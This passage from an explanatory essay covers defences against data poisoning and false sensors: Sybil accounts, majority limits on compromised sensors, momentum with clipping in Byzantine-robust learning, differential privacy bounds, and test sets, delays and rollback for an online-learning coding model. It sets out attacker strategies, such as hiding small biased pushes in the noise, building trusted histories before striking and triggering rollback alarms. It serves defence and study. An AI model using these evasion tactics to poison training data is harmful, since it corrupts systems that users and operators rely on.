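The attacker can respond by opening seventy accounts, a tactic called a Sybil attack. A limit on each account does nothing to stop this unless accounts are hard to obtain. If each account costs $20, the limit raises the price of the attack from $20 to about $1,400, which may deter a vandal but not a criminal group. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification, but this slows sign-ups and reduces users' privacy.

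The limit also has to apply within each subject. Otherwise, an account could stay below its overall limit but use all its influence on one library. Honest experts lose influence too, since they may supply most of the useful data about a rare subject.

### Using redundant sensors

It is harder for an attacker to add physical sensors than to create extra accounts. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study systems in which an attacker controls some of the sensors and can make them report anything. An attacker who controls the same sensors throughout gains no extra advantage by choosing when to attack.

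Suppose an attacker controls q of p sensors and the rest are exact. Two different states can both remain possible only if each disagrees with at most q sensors, which means at least p − 2q sensors agree with both. If any p − 2q sensors are enough to determine the state, only one state remains possible. When every sensor can determine the state alone, identifying it therefore requires that the attacker control fewer than half of them.

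With five gauges on the reservoir, the operator can tolerate two false ones. The number may be lower if the sensors measure different things. A vehicle with three position sensors and two speed sensors can tolerate only one false sensor, because two false position sensors could give matching readings that outnumber the third, and the speed readings cannot determine where the vehicle is.

This also explains part of the Apollo attack. The false GPS was one of the filter's two main sources of position, and the LiDAR was still only one source even though it reported more often, so there was no majority of independent sources to outweigh the GPS. A second GPS receiver might not have helped, because the same false signals could affect both.

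### Remembering what each source has sent

An attacker can hide false readings in the noise of real sensors. Suppose two of the five gauges always report higher values than the other three, and the operator takes the median every hour. The median is then the highest of the three honest readings, which is on average 0.85 units too high. Averaging the hourly medians does not remove this error, because the false readings bias the median upward every hour.

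Averaging each gauge over ten hours before taking the median, instead of after, works better. It brings the averages from the uncorrupted gauges closer together and reduces the bias to about 0.27. Averaging over 100 hours reduces the bias to about 0.08, but the average then lags behind the reservoir's level by about 0.57. The operator can avoid this lag by using the long averages only to compare the gauges with one another, because drift in the level affects them all equally and cancels out in the differences. This would expose a gauge with persistently false readings while the filter itself still responded quickly.

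Karimireddy and colleagues prove that memory is essential in a related problem, where many computers send gradients to a central server. The server doesn't know which computers are malicious, but the set stays fixed. If it treats the computers as interchangeable and keeps no record of each one, the error after any number of rounds can be at least of order

δσ²/μ,

where δ is the malicious share, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. With δ = 10% and σ² = 1, this is 0.1 when μ = 1 and 10 when μ = 0.01, ignoring constants. The attacker achieves it by hiding small pushes within the ordinary noise and repeating them in every round.

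Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with clipping. Each computer sends a running average of its gradients, and the server limits how far each average can lie from a common centre. If the running average keeps 90% of its previous value each round, the noise in honest gradients falls to 23% of its original size. An attacker's constant push does not shrink, so it becomes about four times as large relative to the noise. In a test on CIFAR-10, every robust rule without memory, including clipping alone, lost significant accuracy under a repeated attack. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that momentum makes training converge with any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness.

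The attacker can respond by switching which computers it controls. If the set of malicious computers can change every round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) studies attackers who switch between computers and points out that a long history becomes unreliable, because the history of a computer that is now honest may still reflect its earlier misbehaviour. Its method reduces the average history length to order log T over T rounds.

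New accounts have no history by which to judge them. An operator can give them little weight at first, but this also limits the influence of honest newcomers. Accounts that behave well for months before an attack create the opposite problem, because their history makes them look trustworthy.

### How far differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a calculation reveals about any one person's record. It adds random noise and, in neural networks, also clips each example's gradient. This also limits how much one poisoned record can change the result. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, found that private learners resist small numbers of poisoned records, but less well as the number grows.

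The definition shows why. Let κ be the privacy parameter, with smaller values giving more privacy. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and for any possible result,

P(result with one dataset) ≤ e^κ × P(result with the other).

Replacing one honest record with a false one can multiply the probability of a harmful result by at most e^κ, so replacing k records can multiply it by at most e^(kκ). If κ is 0.1 and clean data would produce the harmful result 0.1% of the time, the limits are as follows.

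| Poisoned records | Highest possible chance of the harmful result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 20 | 0.74% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 70 | no limit |

This is a rare case in which a guarantee for one observation extends to a group, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. Noise also doesn't correct the bias that arises when many observations are shifted in the same direction. Suppose the operator counts how many of a thousand users accepted a suggestion and adds the noise needed for κ = 0.1, which has a standard deviation of about 14 votes. Seventy fake acceptances still raise the average acceptance rate from 20% to 25%, just as they would without noise.

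A κ of 0.01 would keep the limit below 100% for up to 690 poisoned records, but the noise would grow to about 140 votes, and the operator could no longer tell an acceptance rate of 20% from one of 25%. If the calculation treats all responses from one account as a single record, k counts accounts instead of responses, and the attacker again needs more accounts.

### Testing, waiting and undoing

An operator who cannot recognise false data may still recognise a damaged model by testing it before release, as Cursor does. Such a test helps against poisoning only if the attacker cannot write to the test data and the test covers the subject under attack. Suppose ten of 10,000 test questions concern an obscure library, and poisoning makes the model fail five of them. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, which an operator would probably overlook. A separate score for that library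 would make the failure obvious. However, somebody has to write enough trusted questions about each subject and update them as the subject changes, because outdated questions would penalise the model for learning something new.

Delaying the use of new data gives the operator time to investigate accounts and see what follows a suspicious run of readings. If a burst of false readings lasts 20 hours and the delay is 24 hours, the operator sees genuine readings return before the first false one affects the estimate. An attacker can respond by sending false readings for longer than the delay. In the reservoir, waiting also makes the estimate measurably less accurate because the level keeps drifting.

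| Delay | Typical error without an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| 10 hours | 0.44 |
| 24 hours | 0.58 |
| 100 hours | 1.05 |

At the fastest release rate Cursor has reported, a one-day delay would mean Composer learns from data about five release cycles old.

Rollback repairs damage after the operator has discovered it. If the operator notices the 20-hour burst as it ends and restores the estimate from before it began, the typical error is about 0.54 instead of 2.9. The longer the attack goes unnoticed, the more learning from honest data a rollback discards. If the data has been stored, the operator can remove the false part and retrain from the older version, though this takes storage and computing time. Retraining is safer than trying to subtract the false examples' direct effect, because Clarke and colleagues found in experiments that later honest data can strengthen that effect.

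An attacker can also exploit the alarm that triggers a rollback. If a system restores yesterday's model and pauses learning for a day after every alarm, one batch of obviously false data per day may stop it from learning at all.
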